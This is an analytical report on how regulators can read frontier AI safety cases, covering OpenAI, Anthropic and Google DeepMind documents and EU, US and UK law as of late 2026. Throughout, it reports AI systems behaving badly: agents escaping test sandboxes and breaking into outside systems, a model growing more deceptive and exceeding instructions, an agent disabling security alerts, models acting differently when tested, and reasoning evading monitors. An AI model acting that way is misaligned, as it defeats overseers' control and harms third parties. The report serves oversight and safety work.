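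The final decision is a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence. OpenAI commits to not deploying a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, but it doesn't define those levels or link each tier to particular safeguards. It does describe one cautious rule of treating a model as having crossed a threshold whenever it can't rule this out. In August 2026 it tightened its safety practices after determining that Astra might have reached OpenAI's most serious level for cyberattacks, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

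That level comes from OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) described as still the foundation of its approach when it published the new framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) explains the older framework's two levels. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model with "Critical" capability could open up new routes to severe harm and needs sufficient safeguards during development as well. The new framework does not map these levels to its own three tiers, so an official who learns that a model is "Critical" has to work out which tier it belongs in.

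Neither framework makes a claim about a particular model, so neither is a safety case. A regulator can still use them to decide what to ask. For example, an official could ask OpenAI which tier it assigned to Astra, how large a margin it allowed, and what would have stopped the release.

### Two choices in the Astra system card

The system card for GPT-6 Astra contains test results and a decision to deploy. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) identifies two decisions in the card that depend on more than technical considerations. She considers both defensible but objects that a reader can't distinguish them from ordinary parts of the method.

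OpenAI trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests, so when the model refuses a task in a capability test, the testers don't know whether it could have done it. OpenAI counted refusals as successes. This choice can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose a hypothetical model completes 40 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails at 30 and refuses 30. Its score is 40% if refusals count as failures, 57% if they are left out, and 70% if they count as successes. Only the last score exceeds a threshold of 60%.

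OpenAI's choice to count refusals as successes is cautious in an inability argument, because it may make the model look more dangerous than it is. But it can mislead when a developer compares two models. Suppose an older model completed 15 of 100 tasks and refused 60, for a score of 75%. Its successor completes 62 and refuses 10, for a score of 72%. The score has fallen, although the new model completes about four times as many dangerous tasks. A regulator can avoid this problem by asking for completions, failures and refusals separately.

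The other choice concerns the model's written reasoning. Many models work through a problem in text before they act, and OpenAI runs monitors that check this text for signs of misbehaviour. Martino Lena explains that, in the card, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor and the monitoring less reliable. OpenAI deployed the model anyway, treating the model's alignment (its tendency to behave as intended) as the main safeguard, and declared that it would accept no further loss in its ability to monitor the reasoning.

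OpenAI could argue that reliable monitors would catch a model that misbehaved, but if the monitors become less reliable, it has to rely more on a trustworthiness argument. Developers learn whether a model behaves well partly by monitoring it, so a loss of monitorability weakens both the safeguard and some of the evidence for the alignment that is supposed to make up for it.

Better measurements could show how much the monitors had deteriorated, but somebody would still have to decide how much deterioration is acceptable. OpenAI has since moved towards a general rule. Its *People must remain in control of the future* proposes shared capability thresholds for the industry and suggests that permission to go beyond the first should depend mainly on monitorability. A regulator would naturally ask whether Astra would have met such a standard in September.

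To remedy this, Martino Lena proposes that the regulator keep a public list of the steps at which developers have to make choices of this kind. Each developer would be free to make any choice, but would record what it decided at each step and why. The regulator could then compare developers and spot the outliers. The list would include only steps that somebody had already recognised as choices, but it would still give the regulator more than it has now.

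### Safety cases for training runs

OpenAI's September guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, address an earlier stage than the system card does. They cover only reinforcement learning, and OpenAI said they exclude both internal and external deployment, according to The Indian Express.

Many of the guidelines deal with what the model learns. OpenAI recommends that people and AI agents check the training tasks for flaws, and that developers penalise a model for exploiting such flaws to collect rewards. It also recommends that developers track how often the model recognises that it is in a test. The programs that grade the model should not have access to its written reasoning. Otherwise training could reward reasoning that merely looks good, and the model could learn to hide what the monitors are meant to detect.

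Other principles that OpenAI has proposed for training frontier AI deal with containment, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Developers should use versions of the model itself to attack the sandbox, the closed environment in which it trains, and should keep records of the model's actions that nobody can alter. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time, the affected training run should pause automatically.

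OpenAI also gives organisational guidelines, including that several senior people should review the safety case for a training run and that each should be able to veto it. The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, lists other headings, including dissent, residual risk, incident investigations and public disclosure. A regulator would want all of these, but thezvi doubts that a developer who did everything on the list would have a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, and worries about OpenAI's reliance on enumerating risks. The doubt seems justified even for present systems, because a developer that followed every guideline would have useful evidence but not yet a claim or an argument.

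OpenAI called the safety case an "aspirational north star", and seven weeks later its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. The document divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxing because it can't yet be sure of the model's alignment, and it trains frontier models without live internet access. Once a model has wider access, the company relies more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system.

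The claim behind this arrangement is that the combined protections at each stage are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. OpenAI supports the claim with "defense in depth", the idea that if one layer fails, others will prevent or limit the harm. As with the chatbot in the previous section, somebody still has to look for causes that could defeat several layers together. For example, a model that concealed its intentions might pass its alignment tests and also get past monitors that read its reasoning.

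As of December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published a completed safety case for a training run or announced that it gave one to a government, though it could have submitted one confidentially. Outsiders can see what OpenAI thinks a safety case should contain but can't judge whether the company's internal ones meet that description. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes adversarial auditing, in which AI agents search for situations that make a model misbehave. The company plans to make this a core source of evidence for its safety cases as the work matures, so some of the evidence is still to come.

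### Anthropic's risk reports and Google DeepMind's safety case

Anthropic committed early to something close to a safety case. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the company's promise of an "affirmative case" about models that pursue misaligned goals. The case would identify the most immediate risks and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels.

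In its 2025 pilot sabotage risk report, Anthropic attempted such an argument. The report covered the risk that Claude Opus 4's own misaligned actions might contribute to a later catastrophe, which Anthropic judged to be very low but not completely negligible. The argument combined several of the types described earlier. Anthropic was moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals, thought it could not carry out complex sabotage unnoticed, and relied on its own monitoring and security. Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since February 2026, made such reports a regular practice. In these Risk Reports, the company describes what its models can do, how they might cause harm and which safeguards are in place, then judges the overall risk.

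These reports come closer to a safety case than OpenAI's published documents do, because Anthropic defends a conclusion about the risk itself. A regulator would still want to know what "very low" means, since the phrase might fit either a one-in-a-thousand or a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. The regulator would also have to ask whether the parts of the argument are independent. If a model recognised its tests and behaved well only during them, Anthropic could be wrong about both the model's goals and its abilities.

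Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is built on alert thresholds. When a model reaches one, the company writes a response plan, which internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council review and approve, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*. In 2025 Google DeepMind also published a safety case in the strict sense, an inability argument. This kind of argument is a good example for other developers to follow because it makes a definite claim that outsiders can challenge, but it covers only the specific harm named in it.

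The table summarises these documents. Its last column lists what a regulator would need to ask for after reading the published text.

| Document | Main claim | Hazards | Evidence and thresholds | Assumptions | Still to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | OpenAI will not deploy a model with unacceptable residual risk | Cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation, loss of control | Three capability tiers, none for manipulation | Tests show the least a model can do | Size of safety margins, definition of "acceptable" |
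| GPT-6 Astra system card, as Martino Lena describes it | Astra is safe enough to deploy (implied) | Misuse and misaligned behaviour | Tests of capability and monitorability | A refusal may hide an ability, and alignment can serve as the main safeguard | Refusals reported separately, limit on further loss of monitorability |
| OpenAI, guidelines for training | None about a particular run | Misaligned behaviour during reinforcement learning | Required safeguards and approvals | Methods will change with experience | A completed safety case |
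| OpenAI, Managing frontier AI risk | Combined protections are sufficient at each stage | Misaligned behaviour from training to release | Safety reviews, attacks on the sandbox | Other layers help when one fails | The internal safety cases, analysis of shared causes |
| Anthropic, pilot report and Risk Reports | Risk is very low but not negligible (pilot) | Sabotage by the model (pilot), wider risks (later reports) | Tests of behaviour and ability, monitoring | Behaviour in tests reflects the model's goals | Meaning of "very low", internal records |
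| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | None about a particular model | Severe misuse and misalignment | Alert thresholds and response plans | Tests give warning in time | How the company applied it to a given model |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 safety case | The model lacks the ability to cause the harm | One kind of harm | Capability tests | Testers brought out the model's full ability | Results for later models |

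### What only the developer can supply

When OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it would admit outside assessors, it listed the internal material they might receive, most of which nobody outside the company can reconstruct. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reproduces the list: model versions saved during training, source code, training and test data, monitoring systems, technical documentation and conversations with staff.

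Internal test results belong in this group when they concern versions of the model that the public never sees, such as one from the middle of training or one without its filters. The design of the safeguards belongs here too. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* describes a "Control Room" that lets OpenAI stop further output from its research workloads within 35 seconds of an order. Outsiders can't time that, and they can't tell how long someone would take to notice a problem and give the order, which could easily be longer than 35 seconds.

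Near misses may be the most valuable thing a developer can disclose, because they reveal failure modes that analysts might never have written down. In one case OpenAI published, a user told an AI agent not to send messages on Slack, the company's chat service. The agent applied this to notifications from a monitoring system and disabled security alerts. The instruction was harmless and the agent was trying to obey it. An analyst could now search for other instructions that a model might apply too widely.

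The number of near misses a regulator sees depends on what counts as one. thezvi wants OpenAI to count an incident whenever a model attempts or intends something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up for strategic reasons. Under a narrower definition, a developer with excellent containment could report almost no incidents while its models tried to escape every day. The regulator would learn that the sandbox worked, but not how much depended on it. Rates of attempts are more informative. Anthropic has disclosed that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of test runs, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*.

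Only the developer can explain why it set a threshold where it did, and that explanation is especially important when the threshold changes. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds. A company may have good reasons to do this, since it learns more about a danger as it gets closer, but it might also do it because the old thresholds had become inconvenient. A regulator can tell which is the case only by comparing the old and new versions and reading the reasons for each change.

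### What outsiders can reproduce

Once a model is public, outsiders can repeat many of the developer's tests. They can measure how often the model refuses requests, run it on published tasks and recruit volunteers to measure how well people do those tasks without it. They can also check the literature the developer relies on, redo its arithmetic and see whether its conclusion follows from the evidence. None of this requires the developer's cooperation, so a regulator short of staff could leave much of it to universities and independent testers, and reserve its legal powers for material that only the developer has.

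Testers who use the public version of a model test it together with its safeguards. If a dangerous request fails, they may not know whether the model lacked the ability or refused, or whether a filter blocked the request. They can therefore check claims about the whole product's behavior much more easily than claims about what the model could do without safeguards.

Tests that outsiders can reproduce exactly may still mislead. In a study that OpenAI describes, models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The company found this surprising, since one might expect a model to behave better when it knows it is being watched. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so such tests may be good enough for a regulator to judge which of two models is safer. They are less useful for estimating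 how often a model will misbehave, which an analyst needs to know to calculate residual risk.

### What is usually missing

Developers' current documents rarely give probabilities of harm. OpenAI says in its framework that it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. But its published tiers describe what a model can do, which is only one factor in the probability of harm. Two models equally capable in biology could present very different risks if one had a million users and the other a hundred, or if only one had a working filter. Goemans and colleagues avoided numbers because they considered them unreliable, but a developer that has made estimates for its own use could disclose them as rough ranges, with the assumptions behind them.

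Hazards that the developer considered and rejected are also hard to find. OpenAI's 2025 update of the Preparedness Framework is a partial exception, because it gives five criteria for tracking a risk closely. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what already exists, and either sudden or impossible to repair. Measurability is an odd requirement for a hazard analysis, because a danger can be just as serious when nobody knows how to measure it. OpenAI put several dangers that failed the criteria, including sandbagging and models that copy themselves without permission, into a second group for further research.

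OpenAI also moved persuasion out of the Preparedness Framework, to be handled through other policies. A year later, the framework it wrote to meet the law included manipulation as one of four categories, but without any tiers. The legal requirements seem to have changed the list before OpenAI could complete the matching analysis. A regulator who had seen only the 2026 framework would not know that OpenAI had earlier decided to deal with this hazard elsewhere.

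Dissent is also missing, since few companies like to publish their staff's objections. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. A rejected recommendation would be among the most informative things a regulator could read. The September guidelines include dissent in the form of pre-mortems, exercises in which staff imagine that a project has failed and explain why. This may help, but the guidelines are for internal documents.

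A developer's safety reports can leave out its own staff's doubts. David Robinson, who oversaw the reports for 12 of OpenAI's frontier launches, wrote publicly after leaving the company in 2026 that its culture was "broken" and that current tests could not guarantee safe behaviour after deployment, as Asianet Newsable reported. He was well placed to judge, though one former employee's opinion doesn't prove that the reports were wrong. A regulator would want to know whether he or his colleagues had raised the same objections before the launches, and how the company had responded. The outside assessors may not find out either. The founder of an AI safety research group complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of them can read the company's internal messages.

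A developer should also state what would make its conclusion invalid. OpenAI has promised to document, for each model under its Frontier Governance Framework, why it considers the risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might fail. If a regulator receives this part, it may be the most practical in the document, because the regulator can watch for each condition. For example, a developer might state that its conclusion fails if users find a method that gets past the filter more than once in a hundred attempts. An official can ask the following month whether users have found one, whereas a claim that the filter blocks nearly all dangerous requests is hard to follow up.

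OpenAI also commits to updating its Model Report under European rules when it has reasonable grounds to think the basis for its conclusion has been materially undermined, for example after further training or a serious incident. Every six months, it checks whether the report on its most capable models needs an update. It will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer under the European code, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.

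The exception for planned releases saves the company from describing a model that it is about to replace, but a planned release can be cancelled. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had become more deceptive and more inclined to exceed its instructions. If a company skipped an update because it planned to release a successor and then cancelled that release, the public would go on using the older model while the regulator held an outdated report on it. The framework sets no deadline for updating the report in that case, so a regulator would have to set one.

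## What the law requires developers to submit and lets regulators do

As of December 2026, the European Union and California require developers of the most capable models to document the models' risks. New York's requirement takes effect in January 2027, and Britain has none. The laws differ in what developers must write, and even more in what officials can do after reading it.

### The European duty and the voluntary code

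The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that offer general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning roughly the most capable ones. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, puts the threshold at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations used in training, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. Article 55 requires these companies to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It does not specify what kind of document should show that they have done so.

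The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice fills that gap. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the chapter. Meta has declined but is still bound by Article 55, so it must show in some other adequate way that it complies. A company that does not sign the Code may also get more requests for information, because the AI Office knows less about what it does.

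A signatory writes a safety framework for all its models and a Model Report on each one. The framework must state who is responsible for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Officials can use these roles to work out whom to ask. The risk owner should be able to explain why the company accepted a risk, and the people in charge of assurance should know whether anyone inside the company checked.

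### What goes into a Model Report

The developer begins the Model Report by describing how it built the model, what the model can do and tends to do, and how the versions on offer differ in their safeguards. It supplies the system prompt, which is its standing instruction to the model, and the written specification of how the model should behave, including the topics on which it should refuse. It also describes how people use the model, including any use inside the company to develop or check other models.

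The next part, the reasons for proceeding, is the closest thing in European law to a safety case. The developer must justify in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable and state the safety margins it allowed. OpenAI's published framework omits the size of its margins, but the company must report it to the AI Office for any model it sells in Europe.

The developer must also list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. In the earlier chatbot example, which uses invented figures, expected harm crosses the threshold once about 0.9% of serious attempts use a method that defeats all three safeguards. The developer could name that percentage as one of these conditions and report every month how close the actual share was to it.

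The developer then explains how it made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it. The Code does not expressly require the developer to report dissent in this explanation, so an official would have to ask about it.

The longest part documents the risk assessment. The developer describes how it looked for risks, what it assumed about the model's use, how large it estimates each risk to be, and how the risks compare with and without safeguards. For each relevant test, it reports the tasks, the scoring, the methods for getting the model's best performance and, where possible, how well people do on the same tasks. It attaches at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and the model's answers, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five examples show what kind of question a test contained, but give little information about how often the model responds in a given way. If a model refused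 30% of the tasks, five random examples would contain no refusals about one time in six.

The same part covers the safeguards and their known limitations, the security measures, and a rough plan for developing the model over the following six months.

The developer also submits any reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers. If nobody outside the company tested the model, the developer must explain why it was exempt. The main exemption is for a new model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. Kodama and Chen say evaluators should have at least 20 business days with the model and, where security allows, a version with minimal safeguards, so they can tell whether the model is unable to do a task or is refusing to do it.

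The last part concerns changes that affect more than the one model, such as a new training method that makes powerful models much cheaper. One of the Code's examples is a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to read. OpenAI's admission that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor is this kind of information.

The AI Office should receive the report by the time the model goes on the market. A developer acting in good faith can take up to 15 business days longer if it provides an interim report with its reasons for proceeding and the wider changes. People may therefore be using the model for three weeks before officials receive the test results that support those reasons. The public may see only a summary. The developer must update the report if one of the listed conditions is met, but no version needs the AI Office's approval.

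### Powers since August 2026

The Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Its powers come in steps:

- Under Article 91, it can require a provider to hand over its documentation and any other information needed to check compliance.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself if the documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including the source code.
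- Under Article 93, it can require the provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk about which an evaluation has raised serious concern, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- Under Article 101, it can fine a provider that breaks the rules, gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, refuses access or ignores a required measure.

The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with an annual worldwide turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

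An official reading a Model Report on the chatbot might notice that the developer tested its three safeguards only separately. She could ask for the results of any tests of all three together. If the developer had none, the AI Office could run such tests itself. If these revealed a serious shared weakness, the Commission could require the developer to fix it.

### What the AI Office has done so far

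The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, a Saturday. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

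Officials then turned to incidents in which AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, relaying a Euronews report, the Commission considered the voluntary accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and demanded more information in October. On 6 November, the AI Office asked both companies further questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, disclosed this in an interview reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

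Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but her officials still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. The Commission can fine a company for withholding what it knows, but every regime that relies on developers' documents is limited to what the developers have noticed.

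In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not announced a breach or a fine.

The Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers tests on models that are not yet on sale. But Bloomberg's sources also said the Commission might treat the escapes as a failure of risk assessment, because the company should have foreseen that its agents might get out. If that argument succeeded, a developer could break the law by leaving a hazard out of its analysis, even if it did so unknowingly.

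The Commission also intends to rely less on what companies tell it. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), it is building secure environments where it can test the most advanced models itself, and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them.

### California's published promises

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations. Stricter duties apply to those that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

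These large developers must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report with summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. The state doesn't approve either document.

The third document goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and summarises "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from the company's internal use of its models. Because the requirement covers "any" assessment, a company with no new assessment would have little to summarise. An official should therefore compare the summaries with the framework, in which the company has to explain how it assesses that risk.

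California can penalize a large developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish a required document, making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or not following its own framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. For a company with annual sales of $20 billion, the maximum European penalty is 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

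Making a company's own promises binding gives its lawyers a reason to recommend vague language, because precise promises carry more legal risk. Suppose one developer promises to test every model for two weeks with a named outside laboratory, and another promises "appropriate testing". If both test for three days, only the first has clearly broken its promise. A commitment that leaves room for the company's holistic judgement, as OpenAI's does, would be especially hard to breach.

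Employees may be California's best way to discover a false document. SB 53 protects staff who tell the authorities that their company has misled the public about catastrophic risk or violated its own policy. The strongest protection covers only staff who assess or manage risk. A former safety employee with objections like David Robinson's would be a natural source.

*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes the thinking behind the law. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies check their claims. The immediate aim is to gather evidence so that lawmakers don't set the wrong rules too early or wait until the harm is done. According to the report, California still has to decide, among other things, which companies to cover, how detailed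 frameworks should be, and which incident reports to look at first.

So far the law relies more on trusting developers than on verifying their claims. It does not require an outside audit or let California test a model, as European regulators can. The Carnegie report acknowledges that the state needs a stronger system of evaluation and better information on serious incidents, and calls SB 53 a "critical first step". Several contributors have since changed jobs, including one now at California's Office of Emergency Services, another at Anthropic, and an adviser to the project now at OpenAI. They know the subject from the inside, but the report is not the view of disinterested outsiders.

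### New York, Illinois and the question of auditors

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows SB 53. Kodama and Chen single out two differences. New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days, and it requires more detail in their frameworks. The added detail should make it harder for developers to rely on vague promises.

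The version of New York's law that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under that ban, a court could have considered whether a model was safe enough to release. The governor and the legislature later dropped the ban and moved the text closer to California's. The law now mainly concerns whether the developer published and reported what the law requires and did what it promised.

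Illinois's SB 315 follows the same pattern but adds audits. Two California bills introduced in 2025 also covered the people who check developers' work, though neither was in force in 2026. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify models, and would have given developers of certified models a defence in some lawsuits. That defence would have given developers a financial reason to write a convincing safety argument, even if they did not need permission to release a model. The certifiers would have needed to be strict, because a lenient certificate would have protected a company against lawsuits from people it had harmed.

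### The federal FRONTIER Act bill

The *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), a bill from Representative Obernolte dated July 2026, is the most detailed American proposal for outside checking. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive reports and write the detailed rules. The published framework, transparency report and quarterly summaries it would require resemble California's. It sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 victims or $1 billion in damage, as do California and OpenAI's framework.

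Large developers would have to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor would see unredacted records and report whether the company had substantially complied with its framework, and the company could not make payment depend on the result. The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a government-licensed assessor to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough.

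Auditing differs from assessment as following a policy differs from being safe, a distinction drawn by Buhl and colleagues. Suppose a developer's framework requires one day of testing for biological risks. If the company tested for one day, an auditor would find it fully compliant, but an assessor could conclude that one day is far too short.

The assessor would report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months, and would have to list any limits on what it could see. An assessor could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it showed that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. Assessors would therefore have good reason to put defects in writing. They might also list every defect they could imagine to protect their licences, and officials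 would have to work out which ones mattered.

The bill supplies a standard that assessors could use: risk mitigation is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is weaker than the British principle of reducing a risk as low as reasonably practicable. For example, a hypothetical model with expected benefits of $100 billion and a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage would be acceptable under the bill, because its expected damage is only $10 billion. If a $50 million safeguard would halve the risk, the model would still be acceptable under the bill without it, but the British principle would require the company to buy it, because it removes $5 billion of expected damage at a hundredth of that cost.

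A company could be fined up to $1 million a day for each violation of the reporting rules. The ban on false statements in transparency reports covers only those a developer makes knowingly. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on when corrective action is required, and much of the scheme's force would depend on those rules.

The bill contains a form of permission, because a large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. That statement covers the company's name, addresses, owners and contact people, so a developer could complete it without analysing any hazards.

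### Voluntary testing in the United States

Federal officials already test some models by agreement with developers. In August 2024, the government's testing body, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. Such agreements let government scientists find problems the company missed, so the company can fix them before they affect the public. They do not require a developer to submit a hazard analysis or wait for the government's conclusion.

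The testers also have modest budgets. The American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and has about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

### Britain's proposed regulator

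Britain has the larger testing institute but no frontier AI law for it to apply. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, that the AI Security Institute is not a regulator. Because companies cooperate voluntarily, the institute has no guarantee that it will see a model before release or that a company will act when the institute disagrees with its assessment.

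Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models. The MPs also heard that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The developers' assurance is hard to interpret because a model that one company calls unsafe might pass at another.

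The committee wants the government to introduce an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to substantiate their safety claims before release and give independent evaluators meaningful access. A new regulator, separate from the institute, could require independent verification, pause dangerous training or testing, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service already in use. Material changes to a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment.

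Ministers would use technical evidence from the institute to decide how much risk society should accept, a question that Goemans and colleagues left open in their cyber template. Under the European Code, by contrast, each developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and promises not to proceed if a model fails them. The committee's approach would give reviewers a common standard and make ministers accountable to Parliament for it.

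The government does not appear to have replied formally by early December 2026. Governments normally answer such reports within two months, so a reply would be expected by January 2027. In September, before the report came out, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), wrote to the committee's chair that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". After publication, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement under which independent experts could check how developers manage their risks. In the meantime, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

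That arrangement is still voluntary. In January 2025, the government agreed with a different Commons committee that AI needed its own legislation and promised to consult shortly on binding rules for the most powerful models, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). Almost two years later, Parliament has still not passed such a law.

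### Information or permission

The table compares the regimes as they stood in December 2026.

| Regime | Status | What someone must write | Who receives it, and when | Official approval | If it is inadequate or false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act with Code of Practice | In force, though signing the Code is voluntary | Safety framework and Model Report | AI Office, by market release, with up to 15 business days' grace for the full report | None | Demands for information, official tests, required changes or withdrawal, fines up to 3% of turnover |
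| California, SB 53 | In force | Framework, transparency report, summaries of internal-use risk | The public, by release for the transparency report; Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months | None | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Enacted, effective January 2027 | Similar to California, with a more detailed framework | Similar to California | None | Civil penalties |
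| US FRONTIER Act | Bill | Framework, transparency report, internal-use summaries, outside audits and assessments | The public and the Commerce Department, with assessments at least every six months | Licensed assessors judge adequacy | Up to $1 million per violation per day for reporting failures, corrective action under future rules |
| UK committee's scheme | Recommendation | Independently scrutinised safety assessment | New regulator, before release of a high-risk system | Regulator could delay or prohibit release | Pause, prohibition or suspension |
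| US and UK government testing | Voluntary | No prescribed safety document | Government testers, as agreed | None | No legal consequence under the arrangement |

No enacted regime requires an official to accept the developer's safety argument before a model is released. Regulators use the document only as a source of information. The EU comes closest to requiring approval, because the Commission can take a model off the market after release. By then, however, people and businesses may already depend on the model, and if its weights have been published, a recall cannot retrieve them.

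The committee's scheme would come closer still, but a power to prohibit a release is weaker than a licensing requirement if the developer may go ahead whenever the regulator hasn't objected. Suppose three developers each submit a thousand pages in the same week, and the regulator has only enough experts to read one submission properly. The other two models would have to wait if they needed a licence, but if the regulator could only prohibit releases, they would go on sale with their submissions unread unless it blocked them in time.

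## How a regulator or outside reviewer tests the document

People who try to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence in its favour, so the safety engineer Nancy Leveson advises reviewers to try to show that it is unsafe. Six reviewers led by Stephen Barrett took this approach to Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case and described their experience in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). The most similar work they knew of was a series of reviews of Anthropic's risk reports by METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models.

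### The steps of a review

The table sets out an eight-step review, using the invented chatbot from earlier as the example. Its developer claims that misuse causes fewer than 0.01 harmful events a year because an attacker has to get past the refusal training, the filter and the account check.

| Step | What the reviewer does | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the scope | Finds out which version, which users and which decision the claim covers | The full document, a description of the system and its setting, someone who can answer questions |
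| 2. Challenge the hazard list | Writes her own list, then compares it with the developer's | Hazard log, control diagram, records of near misses |
| 3. Look for defeaters | Asks what would make each claim and side-claim false | The argument in structured form, with the doubts the developer already knows about |
| 4. Trace claims to raw evidence | Recalculates the filter's 5% failure rate from individual test results | Test data, transcripts, logs |
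| 5. Repeat the key tests | Attacks all three safeguards together | The chatbot, and a version without the filter |
| 6. Examine the assumptions | Asks why the developer thinks the safeguards fail independently | Engineers, in private if possible |
| 7. Record the open points | Lists the remaining doubts and how much each one matters | The developer's replies |
| 8. Decide | Accepts the case, accepts it with conditions, asks for more, or refuses | Legal authority |

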